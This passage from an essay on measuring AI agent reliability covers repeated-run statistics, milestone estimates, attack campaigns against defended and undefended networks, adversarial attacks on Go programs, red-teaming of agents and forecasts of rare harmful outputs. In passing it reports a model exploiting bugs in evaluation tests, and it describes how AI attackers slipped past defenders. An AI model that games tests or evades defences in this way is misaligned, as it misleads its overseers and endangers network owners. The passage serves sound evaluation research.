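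Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of runs. If its success probability had been 66.5% on every task, it would have completed about 0.03% of the tasks in all 20 runs. It actually completed 47.5% of the tasks in all 20 runs. Its success was therefore close to certain on almost half the tasks and averaged 36% on the others.

Kimi-K3, a model with freely available weights, looks only moderately worse on single runs, at 57.4%, but it completed just 17.6% of tasks in all 20 runs. The smaller Qwen3.8-27B succeeded in 51.7% of runs, completing 89.4% of the tasks at least once and 10.9% every time. A company deciding whether to let it handle bookings unsupervised should look at the 10.9%. If the tasks were attacks and failed attempts had no consequences for the attacker, the 89.4% would matter more, and by that measure the model looks highly capable despite failing in about half its runs.

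Even the floor somewhat overstates reliability. A task that an agent completes 20 times in a row may still have a failure rate of up to 14%, by the same calculation that gave the limits for "The Last Ones". Qwen3.8-27B failed all 20 runs on roughly a tenth of the tasks. Some of those may be impossible for it, while it may complete others one time in fifty, and 20 runs are too few to tell which are which.

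Lia and Roy Dipta (2026), in *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, measured ceilings and floors while changing the environment around a task. They added hazards such as a message from someone with no authority to change the user's request, or a tool failure that left it unclear whether an action had been carried out. With all the hazards present, GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate fell from 92.5% to 29.5%. If each attempt had the same independent 29.5% chance of success, the model would have a 75% chance of succeeding at least once in four attempts, but the measured rate was 44%. Retrying did not make up for the hazards for 12 of the 13 models with repeated runs, which were less likely to succeed at least once in four attempts with the hazards than in a single attempt without them.

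In *Capable but Unreliable*, Wilson Lee (2026) found a similar pattern in older results from 22 models on 108 office and computing tasks, with three runs for each of 2,286 combinations of model and task. All three runs failed in 65% of the combinations and succeeded in 12.5%. Only 22.5% had mixed results.

| Results | Runs per task | Success per run | At least once: observed | At least once: equal odds | Every time: observed | Every time: equal odds |
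|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, Li and colleagues | 20 | 51.7% | 89.4% | over 99.9% | 10.9% | 0.0002% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with hazards, Lia and Roy Dipta | 4 | 29.5% | 44% | 75% | about 17% | 0.8% |
| 22 models, Lee | 3 | 23.6% | 35% | 55% | 12.5% | 1.3% |

The "equal odds" columns assume that every run has the same independent chance of success. This necessarily overstates the ceiling and understates the floor in all three rows. Part of the spread in the last row comes from pooling strong and weak models, so it doesn't measure how any one model's success varies across tasks. The other two rows don't have this problem.

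Some groups of tasks come close to the extreme case where retries are useless. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) gave agents three attempts at each of its analytical tasks. In one category of 48 tasks, GLM-5.3-Flash completed 54% at least once and 31% every time, so retrying helped. In another category, it never completed any of the 18 tasks. For each task in one category, GPT-6 Astra either succeeded on all three attempts or failed on all three, so its pass@3 and pass^3 were equal.

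Applying any of these ceilings to a real campaign requires an assumption about how failed attempts affect later ones. Li and colleagues restored the company's records before every run so that one attempt could not affect the next. In a real company, changes to the records would persist, and an agent that has cancelled the wrong booking may have made the task impossible. An intruder's failed attempt can also make the next one harder, by alerting somebody, or easier, by revealing how the network is arranged. The runs at "The Last Ones" do not measure the effect of alerting somebody, since the network has no active defenders.

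### Testing one step at a time

When complete successes are too rare to count, an evaluator can divide a task into milestones and test each separately. Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed this method in 2024. As Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, explain it, the evaluator starts the agent at each milestone as though it had already completed the earlier ones. The estimated chance of completing the whole task is then

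P(task) = P(1) × P(2 given 1) × P(3 given 1 and 2) × …

Suppose a task has four milestones, each with a success probability of 0.1. An agent would complete the whole task once in 10,000 runs on average, so a hundred complete runs would almost certainly all fail and give little information about the success rate. A hundred runs at each milestone would produce about ten successes per milestone, and multiplying the four rates would give an estimate near 0.0001. Højmark and colleagues prove that, for the same number of samples per estimate, dividing a task into milestones reduces the random variation in the result, provided the milestones are necessary for completing the task.

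Multiplying the step probabilities also explains why an ability can seem to appear suddenly. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* considers a problem with five steps. If the chance of success is 0.3 per step, the chance of solving the whole problem is 0.3^5, or about 0.002, and 128 attempts would probably all fail. At 0.7 per step, the chance of solving it is 0.17. The paper trained models only on single operations in invented systems of algebra, then tested them on problems that combined two to five operations. The product of the step probabilities predicted success on the combined problems well, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96. An evaluator who tracked only complete solutions would have missed most of the earlier progress on individual steps.

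Unlike the invented algebra problems, which had a fixed series of operations, real tasks often have several routes to the goal, and Højmark and colleagues showed that this biases the milestone method. They used ten tasks chosen to suit the method, in which each part depended on the one before. GPT-4o attempted most of them and the older GPT-3.5 Turbo attempted the easier ones, with 100 complete runs per task and 100 samples per milestone. When a complete run counted as a success only if the agent submitted the correct answer at every milestone in order, the method worked well, and the true success rate fell outside the estimate's 97.5% interval on only one task.

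The researchers then counted any run with the correct final answer as a success, which is how most people would judge a task. By this measure, the true rate fell outside the interval on seven of the ten tasks, and the method consistently underestimated it. Agents were reaching the answer after skipping a milestone or completing the milestones in a different order. In a crossword, for example, a solver can fill in the words in almost any order.

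For a dangerous task, an underestimate is worse than an overestimate. The models in the experiment are now old, but the cause of the bias remains. Better models may well find more routes that the evaluator did not think of, as GPT-5.6 Sol did when it exploited bugs in METR's tests.

Phuong and colleagues had an expert help with tasks that an agent could not complete even when they were divided into milestones. The agent proposed several next actions, ranked by the probability the model assigned them, and the expert chose the first one that seemed likely to help. To account for this help, the method multiplied the estimated success probability by 1/(i(i + 1)) when the expert chose the proposal in position i. This factor is 1/2 for the top proposal, 1/6 for the second and 1/12 for the third.

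The method lowers its estimate at each step even when the agent needed no help. If the top proposal is right at each of ten steps, the estimated probability of success is (1/2)^10, or less than one in a thousand, even though the agent might succeed every time. Højmark and colleagues found that the estimates had little correlation with true success rates and were always too low. They judged the method unreliable for decisions about safety and suggested borrowing better techniques from engineers and physicists who estimate the chances of rare events.

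Milestones still help show where an agent gets stuck. The April version of Mythos Preview failed to finish "Cooling Tower", a network built to test attacks on industrial equipment, but it got stuck on the ordinary office computing sections. The institute said the result did not necessarily show that the model was bad at attacking industrial systems. Starting the model just after the office sections would have tested this directly.

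### What a failed attempt erases

Multiplying milestone probabilities gives the chance of completing a task in one uninterrupted pass. The chance of success over a campaign of repeated attempts also depends on how much progress survives a failure. An intruder who fails to break into a database may still have the passwords they stole the day before, or may have lost access to the network and have to start again.

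Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, work out how much difference this makes. They consider a chain of k milestones and a campaign of B attempts, where each attempt is one try at one milestone. Under full reset, any failure sends the agent back to the beginning. Under full retention, the agent keeps every milestone it has passed, so a failure costs only the attempt. When the success probability p is the same small number at each milestone, the chance of completing the chain is approximately

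full reset: B × p^k

full retention: (B × p)^k / k!

where k! is k × (k − 1) × … × 1. The approximations hold only while the results are small. Under full reset the agent needs k successes in a row, and there are about B places where such a row could begin. Under full retention it needs k successes anywhere in the campaign, and there are far more ways to arrange them.

If an agent has 100 attempts at a chain of four milestones, with a success probability of 0.1 at each, it completes the chain slightly less than 1% of the time under full reset. Under full retention, with the same success probability at each milestone, it needs only four successes anywhere in the 100 attempts and completes the chain more than 99% of the time.

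Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues apply the calculation to one of the original milestone tests, in which Phuong and colleagues ran two early Gemini models on a task called "Implement paper". Each model was started ten times at each of four milestones, and all forty of its runs failed. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call such a record a clean sheet. They calculate how long a campaign could be while keeping the chance of completing the task at or below 1%, with 97.5% confidence.

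After ten failures at one milestone, the success probability there could still be as high as 0.31. It could hardly be that high at all four milestones, because the chance of forty failures would then be less than one in two million. If the four probabilities are equal, the highest value compatible with all forty failures is about 0.088. At that value, one uninterrupted run through all four milestones would succeed with probability 0.088^4, or about 0.00006.

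Under full reset, a sequence of four successes can end at B − 3 different points in the campaign, which gives the bound

chance of completion ≤ (B − 3) × 0.00006

This stays below 1% for up to 169 step attempts. The bound is slightly too high because it counts some possibilities more than once, and a computer-assisted calculation extends the limit to 185 attempts. Under full retention, the limit is only 10.

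| What a failure erases | Longest campaign with at most a 1% chance of completion |
|---|---|
| All progress, using the simple bound | 169 step attempts |
| All progress, using the computer-assisted calculation | 185 step attempts |
| Nothing except the attempt | 10 step attempts |

If an evaluator assumed full reset and approved a campaign of 185 attempts, but the agent kept its progress between attempts, the guarantee would not hold. The forty failures do not rule out a success probability of 0.088 per milestone, and at that probability the agent would complete the task in more than 99.9% of such campaigns.

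Many real tasks fall between full reset and full retention. An intruder might keep the stolen passwords but lose a connection to the database, so a failure would erase only some steps. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues represent this with checkpoints that save progress at certain milestones. When the acceptable risk is very small, making the campaign 100 times longer requires about three times as many clean test runs under full reset, ten times as many with one checkpoint halfway through four milestones, and 100 times as many under full retention. To limit the risk to one in 10,000 over a million step attempts, an evaluator would need roughly 1,200 failures and no successes under full reset, and 16 million failures and no successes under full retention.

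The checkpoints also affect which steps need the most testing. In a long campaign, an agent will almost certainly get past a short stretch between checkpoints eventually, even if each attempt is unlikely to succeed. The best plan therefore puts nearly all the test runs on the longer stretches that the agent must complete without a failure, and divides them equally among the milestones there. Testing every milestone equally may use many of the runs on steps that wouldn't stop the agent.

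"The Last Ones" shows how hard it is to choose the right assumption. Ten runs with a 0.3 chance of success each give a 97% chance of at least one success if the attacker starts again from the first step after every failed run. But within a run, the model can fail at a step, keep the access it has gained and try again. A real intruder who stops after 22 steps might be able to resume there the next day. If so, the chance of finishing within a given budget could be higher than an estimate based on independent complete runs.

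All the limits in the table rest on the assumption that, whatever has happened earlier in a real campaign, the agent's chance at each milestone never exceeds its chance from the evaluator's prepared starting state. The tests do not check this assumption, and it could fail in several ways. The agent might learn from its mistakes. It might find a route that skips a milestone, although the model of the task assumes no such route exists. Or it might do better in a situation it created itself than in one an evaluator prepared, because it has already explored the network and knows where it left things.

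The milestone test could also err in the other direction and make an agent look better than it is. Lee found that when an agent used a tool outside the set common to successful runs, the chance that its next choice was also outside that set rose by 22.7 percentage points. An agent that reaches the third milestone by itself may have made mistakes along the way, whereas one that starts there from a clean prepared state has made none.

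A hidden common cause is harder to notice. Suppose a tenth of networks have a flaw that lets an agent pass all four milestones every time, and the agent fails every milestone on the rest. Testing each milestone on freshly chosen networks would give a success rate of 0.1 per milestone, and multiplying the four rates would give 0.0001 for the whole task. The true figure is 0.1, a thousand times higher, because an agent that passes one milestone on a network is certain to pass the others there. This is the problem of spread across environments again, and more runs at each milestone would make the estimate more precise without correcting it.

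An evaluator can check part of the assumption by starting some tests from situations that the agent reached in its own successful runs, as Højmark and colleagues did, instead of from situations written by a person. If the success rates from both kinds of starting point are similar, the human-written ones are more credible. But the check needs runs in which the agent passed the earlier milestones unaided, and the two Gemini models never passed even the first.

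## Environments that contain an opponent

Restoring a network to the same state before every run keeps an AI system's probability of success steady enough to estimate. In a real break-in, a defender may change the network to keep the system out, and the system may have picked that network because it looked weak. The environment then depends partly on the system itself, so no fixed set of weights over environments can describe what it faces.

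### The minimum, the maximum and the cases between

In C(π; w), the evaluator chooses the weights w(e) without regard to where the system does well. An opponent chooses them with exactly that in mind. Whatever the weights are, an average lies between its smallest and largest terms:

min p_e(π) ≤ C(π; w) ≤ max p_e(π)

An opponent who can choose the environment freely will put all the weight on the one where the system does worst, so the result is the minimum over all environments. Someone who wants the system to succeed will put all the weight on the one where it does best, which gives the maximum. Hernández-Orallo treated the minimum and maximum as alternative ways to combine test results, but when someone is choosing the environment, they become forecasts of how the system will do.

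Suppose an AI system always breaks into 10 particular networks out of 1,000 and never into the other 990. If all the networks are weighted equally, its average success rate is 1%, which is also the chance of success for an attacker who picks a network at random. An attacker who can tell which 10 are vulnerable can use the same system and succeed every time.

Most attackers fall somewhere between these two. Suppose the attacker can inspect a limited number of randomly chosen networks and can tell whether each one is weak. The attacker then makes a single attack, which succeeds if at least one of the inspected networks is weak.

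| Networks inspected | Chance that the attack succeeds |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 100 | 65% |
| 300 | 97% |
| 991 or more | 100% |

Inspection is usually less reliable than this. If a scan of all 1,000 networks flags the ten weak ones but also 5% of the others, it produces a list of about 60. An attacker who picks one at random from the list succeeds about 17% of the time, which is far below 100% but 17 times the average success rate.

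Current AI systems seem to be poor at this kind of selection. In *AgentCyberRange*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026) built eight simulated company networks containing 156 machines, 113 of which were decoys that played no part in the intended attack. The AI agents wasted many steps on machines with no exploitable weakness, whereas an experienced tester would have started with the machines most likely to yield passwords or further access. This shortcoming offers limited reassurance, because a criminal can choose the target and leave only the break-in to the AI system.

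### AI attackers against active defenders

When an AI system attacks, the opponent is a defender who tries to lower the system's probability of success. "The Last Ones", the AI Security Institute's simulated network, has no defenders, and the April version of Claude Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in 30% of runs. Suppose defenders were added, and each step carried a 5% chance of alerting one who then locked the intruder out for good. The chance of getting through all 32 steps unnoticed would be 0.95^32, or about 19%, and the success rate would fall from 30% to about 6%. With a 1% chance per step, it would fall only to about 22%. Both detection rates are hypothetical, and a model with evidence that it was being watched might act more quietly.

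AISI announced in April that it would build networks with monitoring and real-time incident response, partly because undefended networks would soon be too easy to distinguish the best models from one another. In May, it was still adding active defences and repeated its caution about defended systems.

In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 attack two simulated networks, first undefended and then defended by AI agents. The attacker had an hour to collect "flags", pieces of text hidden on the machines. The defenders lost almost the same number of flags whether they ran on Opus 4.6 or a smaller model.

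| Defence | Flags captured, 6-machine network | Flags captured, 30-machine network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 6 | 20 of 30 |
| One agent guarding one machine | 4 of 6 | 18 to 21 of 30 |
| A separate agent on every machine | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |
| One agent with control of every machine | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |

According to the paper's summary, defenders cut the attacker's success to between 0 and 55%, but against a single guarded machine the attacker still took 60% to 70% of the flags. In one of those runs it took 21 flags, more than it took with no defence. Each arrangement was apparently tested in only one session, so differences of a flag or two could easily be luck.

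The single defender failed on the small network because two web servers had the same flaw. The defender secured one within five minutes, and the attacker got in through the other. The outcome in such a case depends on who has to commit first. If the attacker can see which of two identical entrances is guarded, the attack always succeeds. If the defender can see where the attacker is heading and get there in time, the attack always fails. If both have to choose blindly, the attack succeeds half the time. An evaluator who reports that a network was "defended" should therefore also report what each side knew and whether the defender could respond during the attack.

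The zeros in the table are less impressive than they look because, on the large network, the defenders told every machine to refuse incoming connections, which made all the servers unreachable. A company that did this would also cut off its own customers. A fair test would count the defence as successful only if the network kept providing its services.

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues also used two more realistic networks from a company that runs exercises for governments and armed forces. The defenders received full documentation, administrator passwords and a 30-minute head start. On the first network, the attacker took control of 11 machines in just over four hours when there was no defender. Against a defender running on Opus 4.6, it took control of 6 machines in twelve hours, but those included the server that manages every account. The defender had changed all the account passwords but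 overlooked the factory password on the monitoring system. The attacker used that password to log in to the system and found the new passwords in a record of the defender's commands.

On the second network, the attacker took no machines in almost seven hours against a defender. Without a defender, it took 3 in its first session, which lasted about four hours, and needed about 48 hours over several sessions to take 16. The fair comparison is therefore closer to 3 against 0. The attacker also failed to get into this network when the smaller model defended it, even though that model had put its firewall rules on the wrong machine. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues credit mainly the strong passwords and login limits that were already in place.

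The experiments suggest that a well-prepared defender can greatly reduce an AI attacker's success, while a partial defence may do little. There were too few experiments to quantify the reduction. The researchers work for a security company and for the firm that supplied the realistic networks, so they have some interest in showing that AI defenders are useful. Opus 4.6 was also a weaker attacker than Mythos Preview in the institute's tests.

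Some of the networks built by Liu and colleagues also had defences: anti-virus software, honeypots (fake services that attract and expose intruders), or a simulated defender that reacted to failed logins and noisy scans. The best system, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 working through the company's Codex agent program, completed 31.7% of the tasks that begin once an intruder has a foothold, and 43.9% at least once in three tries. When anti-virus software deleted a malicious file, agents could alter the file and quickly regain access. They were much worse at staying hidden, repeatedly setting off honeypots and leaving warnings in the logs. Liu and colleagues did not run the same networks without defences, so their results show how agents behave against defences but not how much the defences reduced their success.

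Noisy activity harms an attacker only if somebody notices it. AISI ran AI agents in a private copy of its own systems, with the same detection tools as the live version, and one basic commercial alerting product flagged none of their activity as a security event. AISI also had more advanced monitoring, so the result shows only that one product failed. It is still a reason to be careful with any test in which the defender reacts to every alarm, since many real organisations rely on basic products and may have nobody checking alerts at night.

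### Searching for an AI system's failures

When an AI system has to behave safely, the opponent is a user or rival who looks for situations in which it fails. The clearest demonstration of how far such an opponent can lower a system's performance below its average comes from the board game Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program solely to beat KataGo, a freely available program that plays far better than any human.

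Go programs normally learn by playing against themselves. The attacking program instead played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's neural network to predict KataGo's replies. It began against early, weaker versions of KataGo and moved to stronger ones as it started to win. The attackers could query the network on any position but could not read its weights.

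The attacking program won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo when KataGo could examine 4,096 positions before each move, a setting at which it plays well above the level of the best humans. KataGo plays better when it examines more positions, but the attacker still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo examined 10 million per move, which can take over an hour on good home hardware. The attacker wins by getting KataGo to form a large ring of stones that KataGo wrongly evaluates as safe. KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning is typically above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it loses the ring.

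The attacking program loses to human amateurs but beats KataGo, which beats professionals. No single scale of playing strength can describe all three results. KataGo's success probability is close to 1 averaged over ordinary opponents but about 0.03 against this program. As far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weakness before, although enthusiasts and professionals had been using KataGo since 2019.

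KataGo's developers responded by adding ring positions to a small share of its training games. The original attacker soon stopped winning, and it won none of 50 games against one updated version. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the updated program, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 positions per move. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested more thorough defences, including nine rounds of training the attacker and defender in turn.

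| Version of KataGo | Positions examined per move | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's training compute, as a share of KataGo's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, no special defence | 4,096 | 97% | 14% |
| December 2023, trained on ring positions | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% | under 5% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |

In the new attack in the second row, KataGo gives away two stones for no reason. The last two rows come from different attackers. The one that took less computation to train won only 4% of games once KataGo examined 4,096 positions, so the defence did increase the computation needed for a reliable attack. Extra computation during play also helps KataGo. *Beyond the Board*, an account of this work by the research institute FAR.AI, reports that another attacker's win rate against the December 2023 version fell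 from 65% to 27% as the number of positions KataGo examined rose from 4,096 to 65,536. Replacing KataGo's type of neural network with a quite different one did not remove the weakness, and a newly trained attacker won 78% of games against the replacement.

Tseng and colleagues could easily defend against any fixed attack but could not build a defence that withstood a newly trained one. Every defended version of KataGo would therefore have passed a test that reused old attacks. Tests of language models can mislead in the same way, because developers can easily train a model to refuse a published list of harmful prompts.

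These experiments used a specialised program in a game with simple rules, but more recent work has found similar effects in language-model agents. *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents* (2025) tested agents that are supposed to follow a company's policies. The better defences kept their advantage over the weaker ones however often an ordinary simulated user tried, but the advantage almost disappeared against a system that knew the policy and planned how to get round it. Within four attempts, that system produced a violation more than 80% of the time, even against the strongest defence. A company that compared defences using ordinary users would have learned little about how they perform against a determined user.

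*When Actions Disappear* (2026) compared an opponent that carefully chose which moves to take away from game-playing programs with one that took moves away at random. In a poker game with 50 possible states, the careful opponent had 2.2 times the effect of the random one, and in a version with 5,531 states it had 4.8 times the effect. The programs did not recover with further training. Even the larger game is tiny, and the trend comes from one family of games. If it holds more widely, random testing will become a worse guide to an opponent's success as environments become more complicated.

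### Finding failures more cheaply than by chance

An evaluator can use the opponent's methods before the opponent does. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) did this for a simulated car and a simulated human body. The car failed if it hit a wall, and the body failed if it fell over. After 300,000 training episodes, the body fell about once in 110,000 random tests. An evaluator who ran as many random tests as training episodes would have seen two or three falls.

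A search can learn almost nothing from so few failures. Uesato and colleagues therefore used records from earlier in training, when the agent failed much more often, to train a predictor of which starting positions were dangerous. Their search drew a batch of random starting positions, ran the agent only from the one that the predictor rated worst, and repeated this until the agent failed. For the typical agent, it found a fall after 33 runs instead of 110,000, and a crash after 5 instead of 1,000. When the comparison was made separately for each agent, the search typically reduced the number of runs by a factor of about 3,100 for the body and 198 for the car.

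Concentrating on dangerous situations makes the agent look worse than it is in ordinary use, but the evaluator can correct for this exactly. Suppose 1% of tracks have a hairpin bend, and the car crashes on a tenth of those and never on other tracks. Its crash rate in ordinary driving is 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001. If the evaluator uses hairpin tracks for half the tests, the car will crash in about 5% of them. Hairpins are 50 times as common in the tests as in ordinary driving, so each crash should count for 1/50, which gives 0.05 / 50 = 0.001. In 1,000 tests the evaluator sees about 50 crashes instead of one, so the estimate is far more precise. Adversarial search can therefore help measure average performance as well as the worst case, provided that the evaluator knows how common each situation is and doesn't exclude any in which the agent might fail.

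The method assumes that an agent's late failures resemble its early ones. This held well enough for the driving and humanoid agents, but the Go experiments give reason to doubt it, because attacks that worked on an early version of KataGo did not transfer well to later versions. A predictor trained on early losses might have steered the evaluator away from the ring attack.

### How strong an opponent to assume

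If there are no limits on the opponent, every system gets the same worst-case score, so a developer can't use that score to decide which systems need stronger safeguards. The owner of a network can always unplug it, so the minimum success probability is zero for every attacker, human or AI. Any agent complicated enough to be useful probably has some input that makes it misbehave, so an opponent with unlimited time would show every agent to be unsafe.

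*Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) shows this in an experiment. In a game where two players collect coins, an unrestricted opponent learned to ruin the game by collecting none, so every system it faced scored zero. The researchers then restricted the opponent to strategies that a rational player could have some reason to use. This opponent found real weaknesses. For example, one system assumed that players who meet always pass each other clockwise, and it got stuck when the other player did not move aside. The scores now differed between systems, and those trained against restricted opponents did better.

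The objection therefore defeats the unlimited worst case but leaves room for one with a stated limit. If B is the opponent's budget,

worst-case success within B = min p_e(π), over the environments e that an opponent with budget B can find or create

When the opponent is an attacker choosing where to use the system, the relevant figure is the system's maximum probability of success across environments rather than its minimum. An opponent with no budget has to take whatever environment turns up, so the ordinary average applies. As the budget grows, the result moves from that average towards the minimum or maximum. Tseng and colleagues similarly define robustness partly by how much computation it takes to train an opponent that wins. They also say that a program should not make a losing blunder that a human would avoid, a standard that doesn't depend on the opponent's budget.

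An opponent's budget has to cover how many attempts it gets, what it knows and what kind of access it has, as well as its computation. Wang and colleagues relied on being able to query KataGo's network freely, and their attack was much weaker without that access. Their attacking program won only 6.1% and 3.5% of its games against two other Go programs that it had never trained against.

An evaluator can't try every opponent that a budget allows. Missing a good attack makes a system that has to behave safely look safer than it is, while missing a good defence makes an attacking system look more dangerous than it is, which is the more tolerable mistake. Simulating too strong a defender, however, can make an attacking system look less dangerous than it is. A model that fails against an expert team with a head start may still succeed against thousands of organisations that have no such team,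 and an attacker who can choose targets will choose among those. Evaluations used to decide on safeguards should therefore simulate the defenders of the weakest targets worth attacking. The institute's results on undefended networks remain informative for that purpose, although they are weak evidence of how a model would perform against a bank.

Estimates of what an opponent can do with a given budget also go out of date. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) presents a training-free method of searching for situations in which a system fails, and contrasts it with the computationally intensive learning and look-ahead used in the Go attacks. If such methods become common, an opponent may be able to carry out an attack that the same resources would not have allowed a year earlier.

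Copying an attack can take almost no computing power. Wang and colleagues used the equivalent of 2,223 days on a single graphics processor to train their attacker. One of them, a strong Go player, then learned the attack by studying the records of its games. Playing without computer help, he won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server, and even won after giving it a nine-stone head start. An evaluator who had based the opponent's computing budget on what it took to discover the attack would have rated KataGo as safe from amateurs with no computing power, and that rating would have been wrong as soon as the game records were public.

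## Rare catastrophic failures that an average hides

An AI system can encounter its worst environment by chance, without an opponent steering it there. If one query in a billion leads a chatbot to do something disastrous, a service that answers a billion queries a day will receive about one such query a day. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, objects to judging safety by average performance because a system with an excellent average may still fail rarely and severely. An average failure rate doesn't show where the failures are concentrated, how much harm each one does, or whether many happen at once.

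### Concentration, severity and correlation

Suppose an agent works in 1,000 equally weighted environments. It fails with probability 0.001 in 999 of them and with probability 0.5 in the remaining one. Its average failure rate is

(999 × 0.001 + 0.5) / 1,000 = 0.0015

An agent that fails with probability 0.0015 in every environment has the same average as the uneven agent, but the two call for different treatment. The uneven agent's owner can prevent a third of its failures by keeping it out of one environment, which would not work for the even agent.

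| Measure | Uneven agent | Even agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average failure rate | 0.0015 | 0.0015 |
| Average over the ten worst environments | 0.051 | 0.0015 |
| Failure rate in the worst environment | 0.5 | 0.0015 |

None of these figures accounts for severity. If every failure costs $1,000, the uneven agent's expected loss is $1.50 per run. Now suppose that the bad environment is a chemical plant, where a failure costs $10 million. The expected loss becomes

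(999 × 0.001 × $1,000 + 0.5 × $10,000,000) / 1,000 = $5,001

If the bad environment is instead a practice system where a failure costs $10, the expected loss is about $1. The failure rate is 0.0015 in all three cases.

Correlation matters when many copies of a system run at the same time. Suppose 1,000 copies of an agent each fail on one day in 1,000, which averages one failure a day. If they fail independently, the chance of ten or more failing on the same day is roughly one in nine million. If a shared flaw makes them all fail on the same day, the average is unchanged, but every copy fails together once in 1,000 days. A hospital that could cover for one failed agent might be unable to cover for all of them. Copies of one model have identical weights, so shared flaws are a realistic worry.

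The steps of a single attack can also be correlated, as in the earlier example where a hidden flaw let an agent pass every milestone on a tenth of networks. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues' limits on campaign risk therefore require a cap on the agent's chance of success after every possible history. A cap on its average chance is not enough, because correlated and independent steps can have the same average.

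### Averaging only the worst cases

Conditional value at risk, a measure widely used in finance, is the mean of the worst fraction of outcomes. To apply it to m equally weighted environments, an evaluator sorts them by failure rate and averages the worst fraction α:

CVaR(α) = sum of the αm highest failure rates / αm

For the uneven agent, the worst 1% is ten environments, and their average is (0.5 + 9 × 0.001) / 10 = 0.051. Setting α to 100% gives the ordinary average, and shrinking it until it covers a single environment gives the maximum. For a dangerous task, the evaluator would average the highest success rates instead. The measure also works with losses. In the chemical plant example, the mean expected loss is about $500,000 over the worst 1% of environments, compared with $5,001 over all of them.

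Conditional value at risk shows when risk is concentrated in a few environments, and unlike the maximum, it doesn't depend on a single outlier. But it does depend on α, which sets how many of the worst environments are averaged. Averaging over the worst 10% lowers the uneven agent's figure from 0.051 to 0.006, so a developer who chose α after seeing the results could make the agent look much safer.

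Looking only at the worst-scoring environments also magnifies luck, just as picking the best-scoring of several prompts does. If an agent fails 0.1% of the time in every environment and an evaluator runs it 100 times in each of 1,000 environments, the ten that look worst will have an observed failure rate of about 1.5%, roughly 15 times the true rate. Fresh runs in those ten environments would correct the error.

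More runs would not help if the evaluator had left out the bad environment. A random selection of 100 of the 1,000 environments misses it 90% of the time. The average, the conditional value at risk and the maximum would then all be about 0.001, whatever the value of α. This example also makes the evaluator's task easier by assuming a complete list of environments to draw from.

### Forecasting failures that have not yet happened

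In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict rare failures from near misses. A model that answers a query safely once may answer it harmfully on the thousandth try, so each query has some probability of producing the harmful behaviour, which they call its elicitation probability. Two sets of queries that both produced only safe answers can have very different elicitation probabilities, and the highest ones in a set suggest how high they might be in a larger set.

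Suppose that one test query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10^(−4), and one in 1,000 has a probability of at least 10^(−3). As the queries become ten times rarer, the size of the exponent falls from 4 to 3. The forecast assumes that every further factor of ten in rarity also reduces it to three quarters of its previous size.

| Number of queries | Highest elicitation probability to expect | Basis |
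|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001 | test data |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | test data |
| 10,000 | 0.006 | forecast |
| 100,000 | 0.02 | forecast |
| 1 million | 0.05 | forecast |

In the full method, each elicitation probability p becomes a score, ψ = −log(−log p). Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima such as record floods, implies that under fairly general conditions the highest scores follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the one known as the Gumbel pattern, in which

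log(share of queries scoring above ψ) = aψ + b

holds approximately for high scores. They fit this straight line to the ten highest scores in the test set and extend it to the number of queries expected in deployment.

They tested the method on automatically generated attempts to obtain dangerous chemical and biological information, covering 19 substances, with two Claude models and their base versions. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst-query risk, the highest elicitation probability, among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. They compared these forecasts with those of a log-normal baseline, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, so ordinary queries largely determine its forecast for extreme ones.

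| Result | Gumbel method | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts of worst-query risk that were too low | 34% | 72% |
| Average error in worst-query risk, in powers of ten | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Average error in the share of queries above a set risk level, from 1,000 queries, in powers of ten | 0.76 | 4.04 |
| Average error in the chance of at least one harmful output, from 1,000 queries, in powers of ten | 1.3 | 2.5 |

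The Gumbel forecasts of worst-query risk were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of about 3,000 or more on average. The probabilities were mostly tiny, so the absolute errors were small, but the forecasts would be of limited help to a developer who needs to distinguish one failure in a million from one in a billion.

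Underestimating is more dangerous than overestimating. The Gumbel method underestimates less than half as often as the baseline, but it still does so about a third of the time.

The last row of the table shows a risk that a search for the single worst query would miss. If each of 100,000 queries has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful output, the chance of at least one harmful output is 63%. Jones and colleagues also found in their data that the combined risk could be high even when no single query was likely to produce harm.

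Most of these tests used the probability of one fixed harmful sentence as a stand-in for harm, because researchers can calculate it without generating thousands of answers. A smaller experiment sampled complete answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed 0.5. The method also did well on multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown, although a model's choice between two written options may be a poor guide to its actions.

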